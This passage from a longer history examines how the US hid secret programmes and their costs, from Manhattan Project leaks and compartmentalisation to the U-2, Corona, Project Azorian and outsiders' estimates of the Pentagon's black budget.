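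Turnover explains the gap. Construction crews lost an average of about 20 per cent of their workers a month at Hanford and 17 per cent at Oak Ridge. A site with 1,000 jobs that replaces 17 per cent of its workers every month hires 170 people a month, or 2,040 a year. By the end of the year, more than 3,000 people have held those jobs and about 2,000 of them have left.

The project's 485,000 hires average about 1,100 for each of the 435 House seats, though they may represent fewer individuals, since some people probably took more than one job on the project. Workers clustered near the sites, but few House members can have been far from someone who had helped build a factory without being told what it would make.

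Hardly any of these workers knew the purpose of their work. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most. Staff at the electromagnetic plant got a plausible but false account of what they were making, with a warning that they were told it only so they could do their jobs. This cover story protected the plant's purpose but did nothing to stop workers from talking about the plant's size.

Hanford's neighbours could also see a lot. The Army's land purchases there displaced many people and led to court cases. When the contractor Du Pont began looking for housing for thousands of workers in spring 1943, residents resented it, and rumours and criticism reached the local newspapers. Lieutenant Colonel Franklin Matthias, the Army's engineer at Hanford, and his staff responded by giving talks to local service clubs.

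### Newspapers, radio and company filings

Wartime press censorship in the United States was voluntary. The Office of Censorship sent editors and broadcasters lists of subjects to avoid and tried to stop offending stories before they spread, but it could not fine anyone. In February 1943, Bush proposed bringing atomic energy under this system. Groves and the head of Army intelligence hesitated, fearing this might do more harm than good.

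They had some reason to worry, because anyone who reads a list of forbidden subjects learns which subjects are important. On 28 June 1943 the Office asked editors across the country not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons, heavy water, uranium or plutonium, among other things. The request gave newsrooms the word "plutonium", for which the Manhattan District itself used the code name "94".

Censors also persuaded Groves to permit some local news. They argued that total silence around Hanford or Oak Ridge would attract more attention than ordinary stories about land cases and housing, as long as nobody explained what the sites were for or connected them. Los Alamos was isolated enough for the Army to try to keep it out of the papers altogether. District staff watched about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips.

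There were several leaks. In late 1943 Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's draft service on a secret weapon from Oak Ridge that might end the war, and the Office of Censorship had the story withdrawn. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, which appears to reprint Groves's memoir, describes a radio talk on atomic explosions as potentially the most damaging breach. The newsreader, who had not written the script, delivered it from a small affiliated station to fit his travel plans, and apparently nobody there had checked it against the censorship code.

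*The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) identifies a March 1944 article in the *Cleveland Press* as the worst leak. John Raper wrote the article, headed "Forbidden City", after a holiday in New Mexico. He named Los Alamos and its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, estimated the population at five or six thousand, and reported talk of huge explosions. He also passed on a theory that Oppenheimer was building a ray to stop aircraft engines.

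Colonel Whitney Ashbridge, the commander at Los Alamos, was furious with the newspaper, but he told Groves that his security chief doubted anyone could have prevented the leak. Thousands of local people had worked on the site, its staff shopped in Santa Fe, and Oppenheimer was well known there. The Office of Censorship stopped *Time* magazine from following up the story. Groves considered having the reporter, Raper, drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

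Company filings could also have revealed secrets, and the voluntary press code did not cover them. The law requires a firm registering shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission to describe its business to investors. A description of a huge new plant or contract could have helped an attentive reader work out what the government was buying. District security officials therefore examined contractors' stock registration statements, along with their correspondence and recruitment programmes.

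### Leaks and spies

The District's security agents handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked secret information, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They also investigated about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have come from careless talk. One investigation began after southern clergymen gave a series of sermons contrasting the energy in uranium-235 with the greater power of God. Agents traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

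The figure of 1,500 is therefore a poor measure of how much leaked, because it includes incidents that revealed nothing and omits leaks the agents never found. It also omits people who worked out the secret without a leak. Seven Indian scientists touring the United States in early 1945 asked to see the uranium plant in Tennessee. When alarmed officials looked for their source, the scientists replied that any technical person could have deduced what was going on.

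The most damaging leaks were the ones American counterintelligence missed. Soviet agents were receiving information from the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley by early 1943 and from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago by early 1944. American investigators discovered those contacts and removed the employees involved. But at Los Alamos, the physicist Klaus Fuchs and the Army sergeant David Greenglass passed on technical information, and counterintelligence did not find out until after the war. British authorities did not arrest Fuchs until 1950.

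The District did not realise that it had failed to stop espionage. In its internal history, quoted in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014), the District expressed confidence that prompt action had stopped spies from passing on "any substantial amount" of information. When Truman told Stalin on 24 July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about it, and almost certainly knew more than most members of Congress did.

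Secrecy seems to have worked much better against Germany and Japan. American investigators found no Axis espionage against the project during the war. Wellerstein thinks this was partly luck, since an attentive enemy could have put together many of the public clues, as the Soviet Union did.

The project also relaxed security when it needed particular people. In 1943 Colonel Boris Pash, who was investigating Soviet espionage at Berkeley, reported that Oppenheimer might still have Communist connections. Groves cleared Oppenheimer anyway because he considered him "absolutely essential". Bush had taken a similar position in February 1942, when the Navy would not clear the physicist Arthur Compton. He argued that the public was already speculating about fission, and that a scientist who knew about it might talk less inside the project, under oath and observation, than outside it.

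### What compartmentalisation cost

The Manhattan District compartmentalised groups as well as individuals. Managers split staff into small teams that could not discuss or inspect each other's work. The physicist Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself.

The laboratories could not have worked under complete separation, so their directors negotiated exceptions. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other. The agreement named the people who could exchange information and ruled out several subjects, including production reactors and development timetables. To discuss the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

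Leo Szilard, one of the physicists at Chicago, thought compartmentalisation had done great harm. After the war he told a congressional committee that it had kept scientists from realising they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. They could have had it eighteen months earlier, he said, but "the two two's were in a different compartment". Groves, by contrast, called compartmentalisation the heart of security and believed it also improved efficiency, because it made people "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity.

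Neither claim can be properly tested, because nobody can rerun the project without the rules. The dates weaken Szilard's claim as a charge against Groves. Roosevelt approved the large uranium plants in December 1942, about three months after Groves took over, so most of the delay Szilard described must have happened under the civilian committees, which had adopted strict compartmentalisation in 1940. Szilard also complained that important matters leaked between compartments anyway. If they did, the barriers can't have blocked quite as much as he said, although late news can still delay work by months.

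Groves had no measurement of efficiency either, and others reported drawbacks that he left out. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after about a month, saying the policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Compton, who was not hostile to the Army, asked in December 1942 for more senior people to be free of the restrictions. James Franck, another physicist, seems closest to the truth. In September 1945 he conceded that the Army had to be strict about secrecy but said the policy had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

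The espionage cases don't settle the argument. Oppenheimer allowed freer discussion inside Los Alamos than Groves wanted, and the most useful leaks to the Soviet Union came from there. But scientists also designed the bomb at Los Alamos, so a spy could learn more there than anywhere else, whatever the rules on discussion.

### How near secrecy was to its limit

The best evidence that members of Congress were losing patience with the secrecy comes from the War Department itself. Patterson had good reason to reassure Stimson, but he reported the impatience and recommended letting a few members see the sites, which the department had refused to do in 1943.

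Memoirs alone would make the story look tidier than it was, with a few trusted leaders and a silent Congress. They are still useful because the lawmakers involved took care to keep the subject out of their papers, as Edmondson found. They are also not always less accurate than wartime records. Monthly figures that Stan Norris posted under Wellerstein's article on the workforce show that the project spent about $857 million in fiscal 1945, which makes the $800 million that Rayburn and Thomas remembered more plausible.

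Outside Congress, opinions differed even at the time on how well the secret had been kept. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* quotes the director of the Office of Censorship, who called it the "best-kept single secret of the war". It contrasts this with Wellerstein's view that an atomic super-weapon was something of an open secret in Washington before Hiroshima. Both men could be right, because the director was concerned with what newspapers printed and Wellerstein with what well-connected people told each other.

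By the spring of 1945, the War Department could no longer hide from Congress that it had a huge secret project. It could still keep the purpose out of public debate, but only if people it did not control cooperated. Reporters had to hold back stories, and members like Engel had to accept a tour in place of an explanation. Nothing suggests that this cooperation was about to collapse, but the department had already made concessions to get the fiscal 1946 money. After another year without a bomb, it would have had to request more from a Congress with more questions. Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, less than six months after Engel's threat.

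## Declassified agency histories: spy planes, satellites and the Glomar Explorer

In February 1945 Patterson had to ask a House subcommittee before moving money from one War Department appropriation to another. Four years later Congress gave the CIA standing permission to receive such transfers and let its director account for secret spending with a signature. Over the next 25 years the agency helped build a spy plane, a series of satellites and a very large ship in secret. Much of what outsiders know about the money comes from histories that the agencies wrote for their own staff and later released with parts blacked out.

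### What the CIA Act of 1949 changed

The act, *Public Law 110*, dates from 20 June 1949. One of its two most important clauses for hidden projects, printed in the U.S. Code under *General authorities of Agency*, lets the CIA receive money from any other government agency, even where other laws forbid transfers between appropriations. The CIA can then spend the money without regard to the limits on the original appropriation. The President's budget office must approve the sum, and the current version, *General authorities*, keeps that condition.

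In the 100-unit budget from earlier, the legislature granted 20 units for fuel, food and transport. An ordinary ministry could not lawfully spend any of that on a secret aircraft. Under a clause like the CIA's, it could transfer 2 of the 20 units to an intelligence service to buy the aircraft, and the published budget would still show 20 units for fuel, food and transport. After 1949 a heading could therefore be wrong about part of its money, whereas the Army's wartime headings had been incomplete but true.

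The second clause made unvouchered funds a routine tool. Under the U.S. Code (2018), the director's certificate is a sufficient voucher for spending of a "confidential, extraordinary, or emergency nature".

Congress still had to vote the money, but after that a particular secret project needed approval only from the director, the budget office and the President, all in the executive branch.

### Paying for the U-2

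In the early 1950s the best pictures American intelligence had of the Soviet interior were German ones from the Second World War. Lockheed had designed a light aircraft that could fly above 70,000 feet, out of reach of Soviet fighters, but the Air Force had turned it down. A small panel of scientists led by Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera, took the design to President Eisenhower. They argued that a civilian agency should fly it, because armed military aircraft over the Soviet Union might start a war. Eisenhower agreed, partly to keep the project out of the Defense Department's bureaucracy and the rivalries between the services, and authorised it on 24 November 1954.

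The main source for what followed is a classified history that Gregory Pedlow and Donald Welzenbach wrote for the CIA (1992). Allen Dulles, the agency's director, put his assistant Richard Bissell in charge of the aircraft, which became the U-2. Bissell asked who was going to pay for it. "That wasn't even mentioned," Dulles replied. "You'll have to work that out." Bissell asked the Air Force the same question at a Pentagon meeting on 3 December, and everyone in the room looked at him in silence.

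He found the money in the Contingency Reserve Fund, which Dulles used for covert work with the approval of the President and the budget director. In mid-December Eisenhower released $35 million from it. Lockheed asked for $26 million to build twenty aircraft, a two-seat trainer and spares. The CIA's lawyer, Lawrence Houston, held out for $22.5 million because the agency needed the remaining $12.5 million for cameras and life-support equipment. They settled on his figure, with a review three-quarters of the way through in case costs ran over.

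Lockheed had begun work before it had a contract. To keep the work going, Bissell wrote a cheque for $1,256,000 and posted it to the home of Kelly Johnson, the aircraft's designer, on 21 February 1955. The two sides signed the formal contract nine days later.

Pedlow and Welzenbach explain that unvouchered funds, besides hiding the project's cost, let the CIA go straight to one company, which could then buy most of its supplies without a public competition at each step. Federal purchasing normally requires public, competitive bids, and every bidder learns something about what the government wants. Avoiding this process saved time and helped protect secrets, but it also removed one of the usual checks on price, so the CIA had to rely on Houston's bargaining instead.

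The bargain seems to have been a good one. In 1958 Lockheed and the government agreed a final price of $18,977,597 for the twenty aircraft, including a profit of nearly $2 million. This was about 16 per cent below the contract figure. The Air Force supplied the engines separately, from orders it had already placed for its bombers and fighters, because the people at the December meeting feared that a separate engine contract would attract attention. Lockheed also saved money by using tooling from another of its aircraft, the F-104.

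Staff costs were scattered too. The project's April 1955 plan provided for 357 posts once the aircraft were operating: 92 from the CIA, 109 from the Air Force and 156 from contractors. This total left out many Air Force people, such as weather forecasters, who supported the flights alongside other work. Anyone who saw only the CIA's accounts would therefore have considerably underestimated the programme.

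Inside the CIA, Bissell gave the project its own contracting, finance and security staff and paid them from separate accounts. He could commit up to $100,000 himself, but anything larger needed Dulles's approval. At Lockheed, senior managers approved the job, but Johnson had to take 25 engineers off other projects without telling their supervisors why.

### Four lawmakers and a weather story

Dulles waited until February 1956 to tell anyone in Congress about the U-2. He briefed Senators Leverett Saltonstall and Richard Russell, who sat on the Armed Services Committee, and asked them whether any House members should know. On their advice he then told Clarence Cannon and John Taber of the House Appropriations Committee, both of whom had been on the Oak Ridge tour in 1945. For the next four years, according to the CIA's historians, nobody else in Congress officially knew about the plane. Even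 the House subcommittee responsible for the CIA heard about it only after the Soviet Union shot one down.

The four learned of the project fourteen months after Eisenhower released the money, when the aircraft was finishing its tests. They could still have objected to the flights over Soviet territory, which had not begun, but it was too late to argue about whether to build the plane. In 1944 the War Department had briefed seven congressional leaders because it needed them to get a new appropriation through committee. The CIA, which had a reserve, needed no such help and told fewer people.

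The U-2 was hard to overlook, with wings like a glider's and landing wheels arranged like a bicycle's. Bissell's staff therefore prepared a cover story that it did high-altitude weather research for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the civilian body that later became NASA. On 7 May 1956 the committee announced that the Air Force's weather service would use a new Lockheed aircraft to study the jet stream, clouds and cosmic rays at heights up to 55,000 feet. The aircraft could actually fly about 15,000 feet higher.

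Several Air Force commands and the aeronautics committee's director had to approve the cover story, so more people had to know that there was something to hide. The first U-2 unit in Europe called itself a "provisional" weather squadron because provisional units did not have to report to higher headquarters. When it moved to Wiesbaden, a busy West German airfield, its commander hoped that it would attract little attention, but people noticed it.

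In other parts of the project, the CIA got better results by doing less to hide the work. James Baker, who designed the U-2's lenses, was also designing unclassified ones for the Smithsonian Institution. A CIA official told him to work on them all openly and not to mark any of the papers secret. Pedlow and Welzenbach call this "hiding in the open" and judge that it worked very well. For a test site, the agency asked the Atomic Energy Commission to add a dry lake bed to its nuclear proving ground in Nevada, where the public was already used to closed roads.

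The cover was weakest against the Soviet Union. Three weeks before the first mission, the CIA's scientific office concluded that Soviet radar would probably detect the aircraft but might not be able to track it. The project's leaders took little notice. Radars in Eastern Europe detected the first flight, on 20 June 1956, although their operators misjudged its altitude.

The next day two of Eisenhower's scientific advisers, Land and James Killian, proposed that if an aircraft were lost, the government should instead admit the flights and say that their purpose was to guard against surprise attack. Bissell's group set the idea aside and planned to keep to the weather story even if the Soviets captured a pilot. Dulles had assured the White House that no pilot would survive. But Francis Gary Powers survived the loss of his plane in May 1960, and the government told the weather story before it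 knew that the Soviets had him alive. The secret had lasted about five and a half years.

### Corona: launches in public view

Bissell also ran the CIA's side of Corona, a programme of photographic satellites that Eisenhower approved early in 1958. Its cover story had to account for visible rocket launches from the Californian coast, satellites that other countries' radars could follow, and returning film capsules that aircraft had to catch over the Pacific.

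The Air Force announced a research programme called Discoverer, which was supposed to test satellite equipment and study how living things coped with space flight. This explained both the launches and the capsules, since biological specimens would have to be recovered, so the programme had to hide only the camera and the film. The cover story could also survive accidents, unlike the U-2's weather story, which failed as soon as an aircraft came down in the wrong place. The first dozen or so attempts all failed in public before Corona returned its first film in August 1960, three months after the Soviets captured Powers.

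People also expect a research programme to publish results, so a long series of launches with few publications looks odd. In 1962 the Air Force stopped using the Discoverer name and launched the satellites with hardly any explanation. By then fewer and fewer people believed the cover story, and the government preferred to say nothing.

The first volume of the National Reconnaissance Office's *A History of Satellite Reconnaissance* (1973) covers the Corona spy satellite programme. The office, whose own existence was secret, took charge of spy satellites in 1961 and decades later got into trouble over its unspent money. An internal history of Corona that the office released in 2018 has one section on improving the programme's cover and another on security headed "Assessment and Conjectures". That heading suggests that even historians with security clearances had to guess how well the secret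 had held. The last Corona satellite flew in 1972, and President Clinton ordered the release of the programme's photographs in 1995.

### Azorian: a secret inside a company

A private businessman supplied the cover for Project Azorian, whereas parts of the government had supplied it for the U-2 and Corona. In March 1968 the Soviet submarine K-129 sank in the Pacific with its crew, three nuclear missiles and its code equipment. American intelligence found the wreck about 1,560 miles north-west of Hawaii, more than three miles down. The CIA proposed to lift it with a giant claw hanging from a ship. According to *The Glomar Explorer* (Robarge, 2012), nobody had previously salvaged a ship from deeper than 245 feet.

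Aid, Burr and Blanton (2010), in *Project Azorian*, summarise the CIA's secret account, which a participant wrote in the late 1970s. The CIA set up a special staff on 1 July 1969 under John Parangosky, who had run earlier secret reconnaissance programmes. President Nixon approved it in August, and the CIA's director, Richard Helms, then put all information about the work into a separate security compartment called "Jennifer", open only to a small group in the White House and the intelligence agencies.

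These few overseers did argue about the project. Early estimates put its chance of success at one in ten. It was nearly cancelled in August 1971 because of cost overruns, and only the possible value of the submarine's contents saved it. In 1972 a committee asked senior officials to review it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of the Navy and two senior defence intelligence officials all recommended stopping. They thought the costs and political risks were growing and the CIA had exaggerated what it would learn. On 11 December 1972, Nixon ordered the project to continue.

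People with the right expertise saw the costs, objected and lost. Their advice also came late, after builders had laid the ship's keel in November 1971. The original schedule had the ship in the water by October 1972. Because the objectors could not discuss the project with anyone not cleared for it, they could not find allies in Congress or the press after Nixon ruled against them.

### Howard Hughes's mining business

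The ship was 618 feet long and weighed 36,000 tons, according to Gizmodo. It would have to sit in one spot in the Pacific for weeks, lowering miles of pipe. In November 1970, the industrialist Howard Hughes agreed to act as its owner (Bennett 2024, *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release*). The public story was that his Summa Corporation would mine manganese nodules, lumps of metal ore on the deep seabed. The ship became the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*.

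Mining was a clever cover story because collecting nodules really would require a large ship, a long pipe and heavy lifting gear. A mining company would also want to hide its methods from rivals, so guards and locked doors would seem normal. Hughes was rich, eccentric and famously secretive, and people would believe almost anything about how he spent his money. He was also the sole owner of his business, so it had no outside shareholders to inform. During the war, by contrast, the Manhattan District had to check what its contractors told the Securities and Exchange Commission about themselves.

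Each group that dealt with the ship saw a different part of it.

**Staff and crew.** The cleared engineers knew the target, but other people had to treat the ship as an ordinary commercial vessel. In November 1973 a strike by a marine engineers' union interrupted the fitting-out at Long Beach, California. The weather at the wreck allowed an attempt only between July and mid-September, so a long strike could have delayed the CIA by a year. Managers could not explain this deadline to the union because they were supposed to be running a mining company.

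The Sun shipyard in Chester, Pennsylvania, built the Glomar Explorer in the open under its public name. A claw shaped to grip a submarine's hull would have been difficult to pass off as mining equipment, so a contractor assembled it inside a huge barge with a retractable roof. The barge could sink beneath the ship and deliver the claw from below, out of sight. The crew loaded 24 vans of classified equipment at Long Beach. A supplier could thus do its own job without learning anything that contradicted the mining story.

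A commercial cover exposes a secret ship to local property tax, a problem an army base does not have. If the supposed owner pays, public money is spent on tax for a government ship, but if he refuses because the government owns it, he gives the secret away. Tax officials also have a legal right to ask about ownership and costs, so they are harder to put off than a curious neighbour.

Rival mining companies could see that someone had spent a fortune on a ship for collecting nodules, and might reasonably have concluded that he expected to make money. Invention & Technology's *Top Secret* notes that the cover story attracted attention around the world. Its success was itself a kind of harm, because an investor who believed it would have been relying on a false signal from the US government.

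Two Soviet Navy vessels watched the Glomar Explorer for nearly fourteen days in July 1974. The mission director had crates stacked on the helicopter deck so that nobody could land there, and a team stood ready to destroy secret material if the Soviets tried to board, but they never did. The crew began lifting the submarine on 1 August, but part of the claw broke on the way up and most of the submarine fell back to the seabed.

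### How Azorian came out

The secrecy began to fail in June 1974, shortly before the ship sailed, when burglars broke into Summa's Los Angeles office and took documents. According to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*, the agency feared that one of the papers linked Hughes to the CIA and the ship, so it asked the FBI for help, and the FBI brought in the Los Angeles police. The search itself started rumours, and reporters began to follow them.

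The CIA had protected the project with its own security compartment, but some of the secret information was in a private company's files. The agency could not look for the stolen papers without telling more people that they mattered.

William Colby, now the CIA's director, asked journalists to hold the story, and for some months they did. In February 1975 he telephoned the head of the company that owned the *Los Angeles Times*, but the newspaper published anyway. Its report was sketchy and wrong in places. The columnist Jack Anderson broadcast more on 18 March, and Seymour Hersh gave a full account in the *New York Times* the next day. Colby's appeal was much like the one Rayburn made to a single reporter during the war, but Colby had many more reporters to persuade and was asking soon after Vietnam and Watergate.

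Colby tried to stop publication, and the exposure forced President Ford to cancel a second attempt to recover the rest of the submarine. Both facts count against the theory that the CIA wanted the story out. Some people suspected this because Azorian made the agency look daring at a time when Congress was investigating it for spying on Americans. Bennett reports that *Washington Post* editors called the affair a political boon for the agency.

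On the day Hersh's article appeared, Ford's advisers discussed what to admit. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger thought a denial would be implausible and wanted to confirm the bare facts. Colby replied that Eisenhower's admission about the U-2 had made the 1960 crisis worse, and that confirming this story would pressure Moscow to respond. Ford took Colby's advice.

When the journalist Harriet Phillippi requested papers on the CIA's attempts to suppress the story, the agency answered that it could "neither confirm nor deny" that any existed. Until then, as Bennett explains, an agency could release records, say that it had none, or say that it had some but that the law exempted them from release. The new answer, which lawyers still call a Glomar response, was the only one that didn't reveal whether records existed. A federal appeals court accepted it in 1976, according to Aid and colleagues.

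### People, cost and years

| Programme | People | Cost | Time from approval to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, under the Army | 125,310 contractors' staff at the peak | $1.9 billion | About 3 years |
| U-2 | 357 planned posts | $35 million reserve, excluding engines | 5½ years |
| Corona | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | About 37 years to official release |
| Azorian | No full count | Up to $500 million (outside estimate) | 5½ years |

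These costs are not adjusted for inflation, and they cover different things. The $35 million paid for aircraft and cameras but not for years of flights, and Corona's total would cover many launches, which makes it hard to compare with the cost of one ship. Azorian's figure, in 1974 dollars, is an estimate because the CIA removed the costs from the account it released. Still, Azorian probably cost several times as much as the first U-2s and stayed secret for about as long, so its larger budget did not obviously expose it sooner.

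The dates also measure different kinds of secrecy. The Soviet Union knew about the U-2 flights well before the American public did, and many people had guessed Corona's purpose long before 1995. Still, no auditor or member of Congress exposed any of the three programs. A foreign air force ended the U-2's secrecy, burglars and reporters ended Azorian's, and a president chose when to release Corona's photographs.

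### What the agencies chose to release

The CIA's U-2 history is a good example of selective release. In the 1998 public edition, the CIA kept the statement that Lockheed had delivered the aircraft on time and under budget. But it blacked out the budget, the final price and most of the explanation of unvouchered funds, so readers could not check the claim about the budget.

The figures appeared in 2013, after an eight-year Freedom of Information Act request. They supported the compliment, at least for the airframes. Richelson (2013) published the fuller text in *The Secret History of the U-2*, with comments by Chris Pocock, a British historian of the aircraft. Pocock found some mistakes and doubted the claim that only the wings and tail were new. He also noted that the history leaves out the Air Force's own U-2 operations, and that a few lines about covert funding were still secret almost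 sixty years later.

Azorian's record is less complete. The CIA released its internal article in 2010 but withheld the size of the overruns, how much of the submarine the ship recovered and what the agency learned from it. Readers would need those facts to judge whether the project was worth the money. Colby wrote in the French edition of his memoirs, which the CIA could not censor, that the ship brought up only the front third, without the missiles or the codes. In 1993 Russian experts concluded that the ship had recovered at least two nuclear torpedoes. David Sharp, who helped run the mission, complained in 2010 that the agency's reviewers would not let him publish a third of his book about the mission.

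The article compared Azorian with the agency's triumphs in aerial and satellite reconnaissance. Thomas Blanton, whose organisation obtained the article, thought it looked more like the Bay of Pigs, the CIA's failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. He argued that the agency had brought in the best outside people for the U-2 and Corona, whereas the planners of Azorian had talked only to themselves. He found a Navy proposal to examine the wreck with a small submersible more convincing. His comparison is a little unfair, since several senior outsiders reviewed Azorian and advised against it, but the project went ahead despite their advice, which fits his criticism.

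Official histories are sometimes unflattering. Pedlow and Welzenbach record the embarrassed silence over who would pay for the U-2, and they call the plan to stick to the weather story disastrous. They were writing for colleagues, who could learn from mistakes. The stronger bias is in which programmes have histories that the public can read. The U-2 and Azorian became public because something went wrong, and the government released Corona when it was old and had clearly succeeded. A secret programme that failed quietly or was never exposed would probably not appear in the table above, so five and a half years cannot be taken as how long secrets usually last.

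## Published and leaked budgets: what outsiders could work out about secret spending

The public didn't learn what the first U-2s had cost until 2013, but the Pentagon publishes a budget every year. It leaves some parts out, though a patient reader can often estimate how much money they contain.

### Reading a budget by subtraction

*Classified Funding in the FY 2010 Defense Budget Request* (Harrison, 2009) describes the usual method of estimating secret spending. Todd Harrison, an analyst at a Washington research institute, used two Pentagon budget books, one for planned purchases and one for research. Both books group budget lines into categories and print a total for each category. Harrison subtracted the published line amounts from each total, and any remainder was money for lines whose amounts the Pentagon had withheld. He then added the amounts for published lines whose names explained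 nothing, such as "Link Plumeria", "Black Light" or "Special Update Program".

Suppose an account has a printed total of 50 units and three lines of 12, 20 and 10. The lines add up to 42, so 8 units are missing. If the 10-unit line has a code name like "Black Light", it counts as secret too, and the estimate of secret spending rises to 18. The method works because Congress generally grants money by account. The Pentagon can leave the amount off a line, but it still needs the account's total to cover the secret work.

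Harrison estimated that the Pentagon requested $35.8 billion for secret purchases and research in fiscal 2010, or 17 per cent of its total request for purchases and research. More than 80 per cent of the secret money was in the Air Force's budget.

Old budgets also help outsiders estimate secret spending. The Wall Street Journal's *Shadowy Spending* (1985) tracked the research budget of the Defense Mapping Agency, which prepared the data that guided bombers and cruise missiles. That budget grew from $70 million in 1983 to a request for $207 million in 1985, and then the Pentagon stopped publishing it. Anyone who had kept the earlier budgets knew what was missing, roughly how large it was and that it was growing fast.

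Outsiders could occasionally infer something about a program from its code name. David Morrison of the Center for Defense Information, a research group often critical of the Pentagon, noticed that unclassified papers called a known air defence radar "Seek Igloo". He inferred that "Seek Axle" and "Seek Spinner" were radars too. But he had nothing to compare with names like "Bernie" and "Leo".

### Money that passes through the Air Force

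Outsiders can do a simple subtraction with the newest budget. The Department of the Air Force contains two services, the Air Force and the Space Force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* gives these figures for the department's fiscal 2027 request.

| Fiscal 2027 request | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Department total, as the Pentagon presented it | 391.1 |
| Less the Air Force | 267.7 |
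| Less the Space Force | 71.1 |
| Remainder | 52.3 |

The remainder is pass-through funding, which other agencies control and spend. Air Force officials call it "non-blue" money and disclosed the $52.3 billion figure themselves, so here the subtraction only confirms it. A reader could also have found the figure by comparing two announcements. On 21 April 2026 the Pentagon presented a total of $391.1 billion, while the Department of the Air Force's *Budget request directs record $338.8 billion to Air Force and Space Force* (2026) left out the pass-through money.

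Pass-through money makes up 13.4 per cent of the request. Its share exceeded 20 per cent in some past years and has fallen mainly because the two services' own budgets are growing quickly. The dollar amount is still rising, from $45.2 billion in fiscal 2025 to $48.3 billion in 2026.

Outsiders can't tell from either the subtraction or the officials' figure who gets the money. Harrison wrote that analysts believed the Air Force's budget helped fund the CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office. The CIA Act of 1949 made such transfers legal, but nobody has published a list of the recipients and the amounts they received.

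In 2018 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to move the Air Force's pass-through money into appropriations for the Defense Department as a whole. It complained that the Air Force could neither change nor manage this money, and that including it in the service's budget gave "a misleading picture" of what the service was investing. The committee put the pass-through at about $22 billion for fiscal 2018, just under half the size of the Air Force's whole procurement budget. According to the Federation of American Scientists, House and Senate negotiators dropped the proposal from the final bill. The Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon's comptroller had written to Congress about it, and the Federation presumed that they objected.

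The change would have made the Air Force's total more accurate without revealing what the secret money bought. Some of the pressure for it comes from Air Force supporters, including the Air & Space Forces Association, an advocacy group that publishes Air & Space Forces Magazine. The association told Congress in 2024 that the public should be able to compare the services fairly. Critics of counting the secret money in the Air Force's total think it makes the service look richer than it is and has cost it investment money, while the intelligence agencies have no similar reason to complain.

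The department also has classified budget lines of its own, which are growing faster than the pass-through. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists $57.0 billion of classified money for the Air Force and $17.3 billion for the Space Force in the 2027 request, a total of $74.3 billion, up from $54.6 billion the year before. Some of the $52.3 billion of pass-through money may also be counted in the classified lines. So although the budget's totals are public, these figures only show that the two categories together cover between $74.3 billion, if all the pass-through money is in the classified lines, and $126.6 billion, if none of it is.

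### How close the estimates come

Outsiders have often disagreed about the size of the black budget. In 1985, people who compared the Pentagon's $302 billion spending plan with its visible programmes told The Wall Street Journal that $10 billion to $30 billion was missing. *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (Maroni, 1989), a briefing for Congress, cites press reports that black spending had risen from $5.5 billion in fiscal 1981 to a request of perhaps $24 billion to $35 billion for 1990. Harrison's figure for 1990 is only $15.4 billion.

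Part of the gap arises because "black budget" has no official definition, so careful analysts can subtract correctly and still measure different things. Harrison counted only purchases and research, leaving out any secret money for wages or operations. Alice Maroni, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, warned that the press figures included some intelligence programmes and therefore overstated what the Pentagon spent on its other special access programmes.

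Analysts' estimates are much closer when they count the same things. An article about secret aircraft on the New Zealand news site Scoop put the Air Force's classified research for fiscal 2001 at $4.96 billion and its classified procurement at $7.4 billion. Harrison later put them at $5.2 billion and $7.0 billion. This suggests that the method is repeatable, but it is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, since both depend on the Pentagon's own accounting.

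Harrison's series contains a better test. Up to fiscal 2007 he estimated the secret spending himself, but from 2008 he could copy it from lines the Pentagon had marked as classified. If his earlier estimates had been badly wrong, the total would probably have changed sharply when he switched methods, but it only went from $34.5 billion to $33.8 billion. The match is worse for individual services. Classified Navy research fell from $2.6 billion to $1.4 billion. That could have been a real cut, or Harrison may have been wrongly counting some Navy programmes with odd names as secret before 2008.

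An estimate of secret spending can fall when existing programmes become public, even if the government is spending no less in secret on new work. Harrison's total dropped from $19.6 billion in fiscal 1988 to $15.4 billion in 1990. Over the same period the Pentagon opened up some of its largest secret programmes, and Maroni noted that the budget for 1990 and 1991 included considerable previously secret data. Some of the money had probably moved from hidden budget lines to visible ones.

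### Two stealth aircraft

Much of the growth in the 1980s came from aircraft designed to avoid radar. The House Armed Services Committee calculated that black funding had increased eightfold between 1981 and 1986. Its chairman, Les Aspin, said a major part had gone to two programmes, the B-2 bomber and a new cruise missile.

The Pentagon admitted in 1980 that it was working on stealth aircraft but kept the B-2's cost secret for most of the decade. In December 1988 the Air Force released an estimate of $516 million per aircraft, which it raised to $532 million the following June. By the later estimate, a single B-2 cost about 28 times as much as Lockheed charged for its entire first order of twenty U-2s, before adjusting for inflation, and a secret programme on that scale was too large to hide in a reserve fund.

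The F-117 stealth fighter stayed hidden longer. The Pentagon first acknowledged it in November 1988, though the press had been writing about it for years under the wrong name, "F-19".

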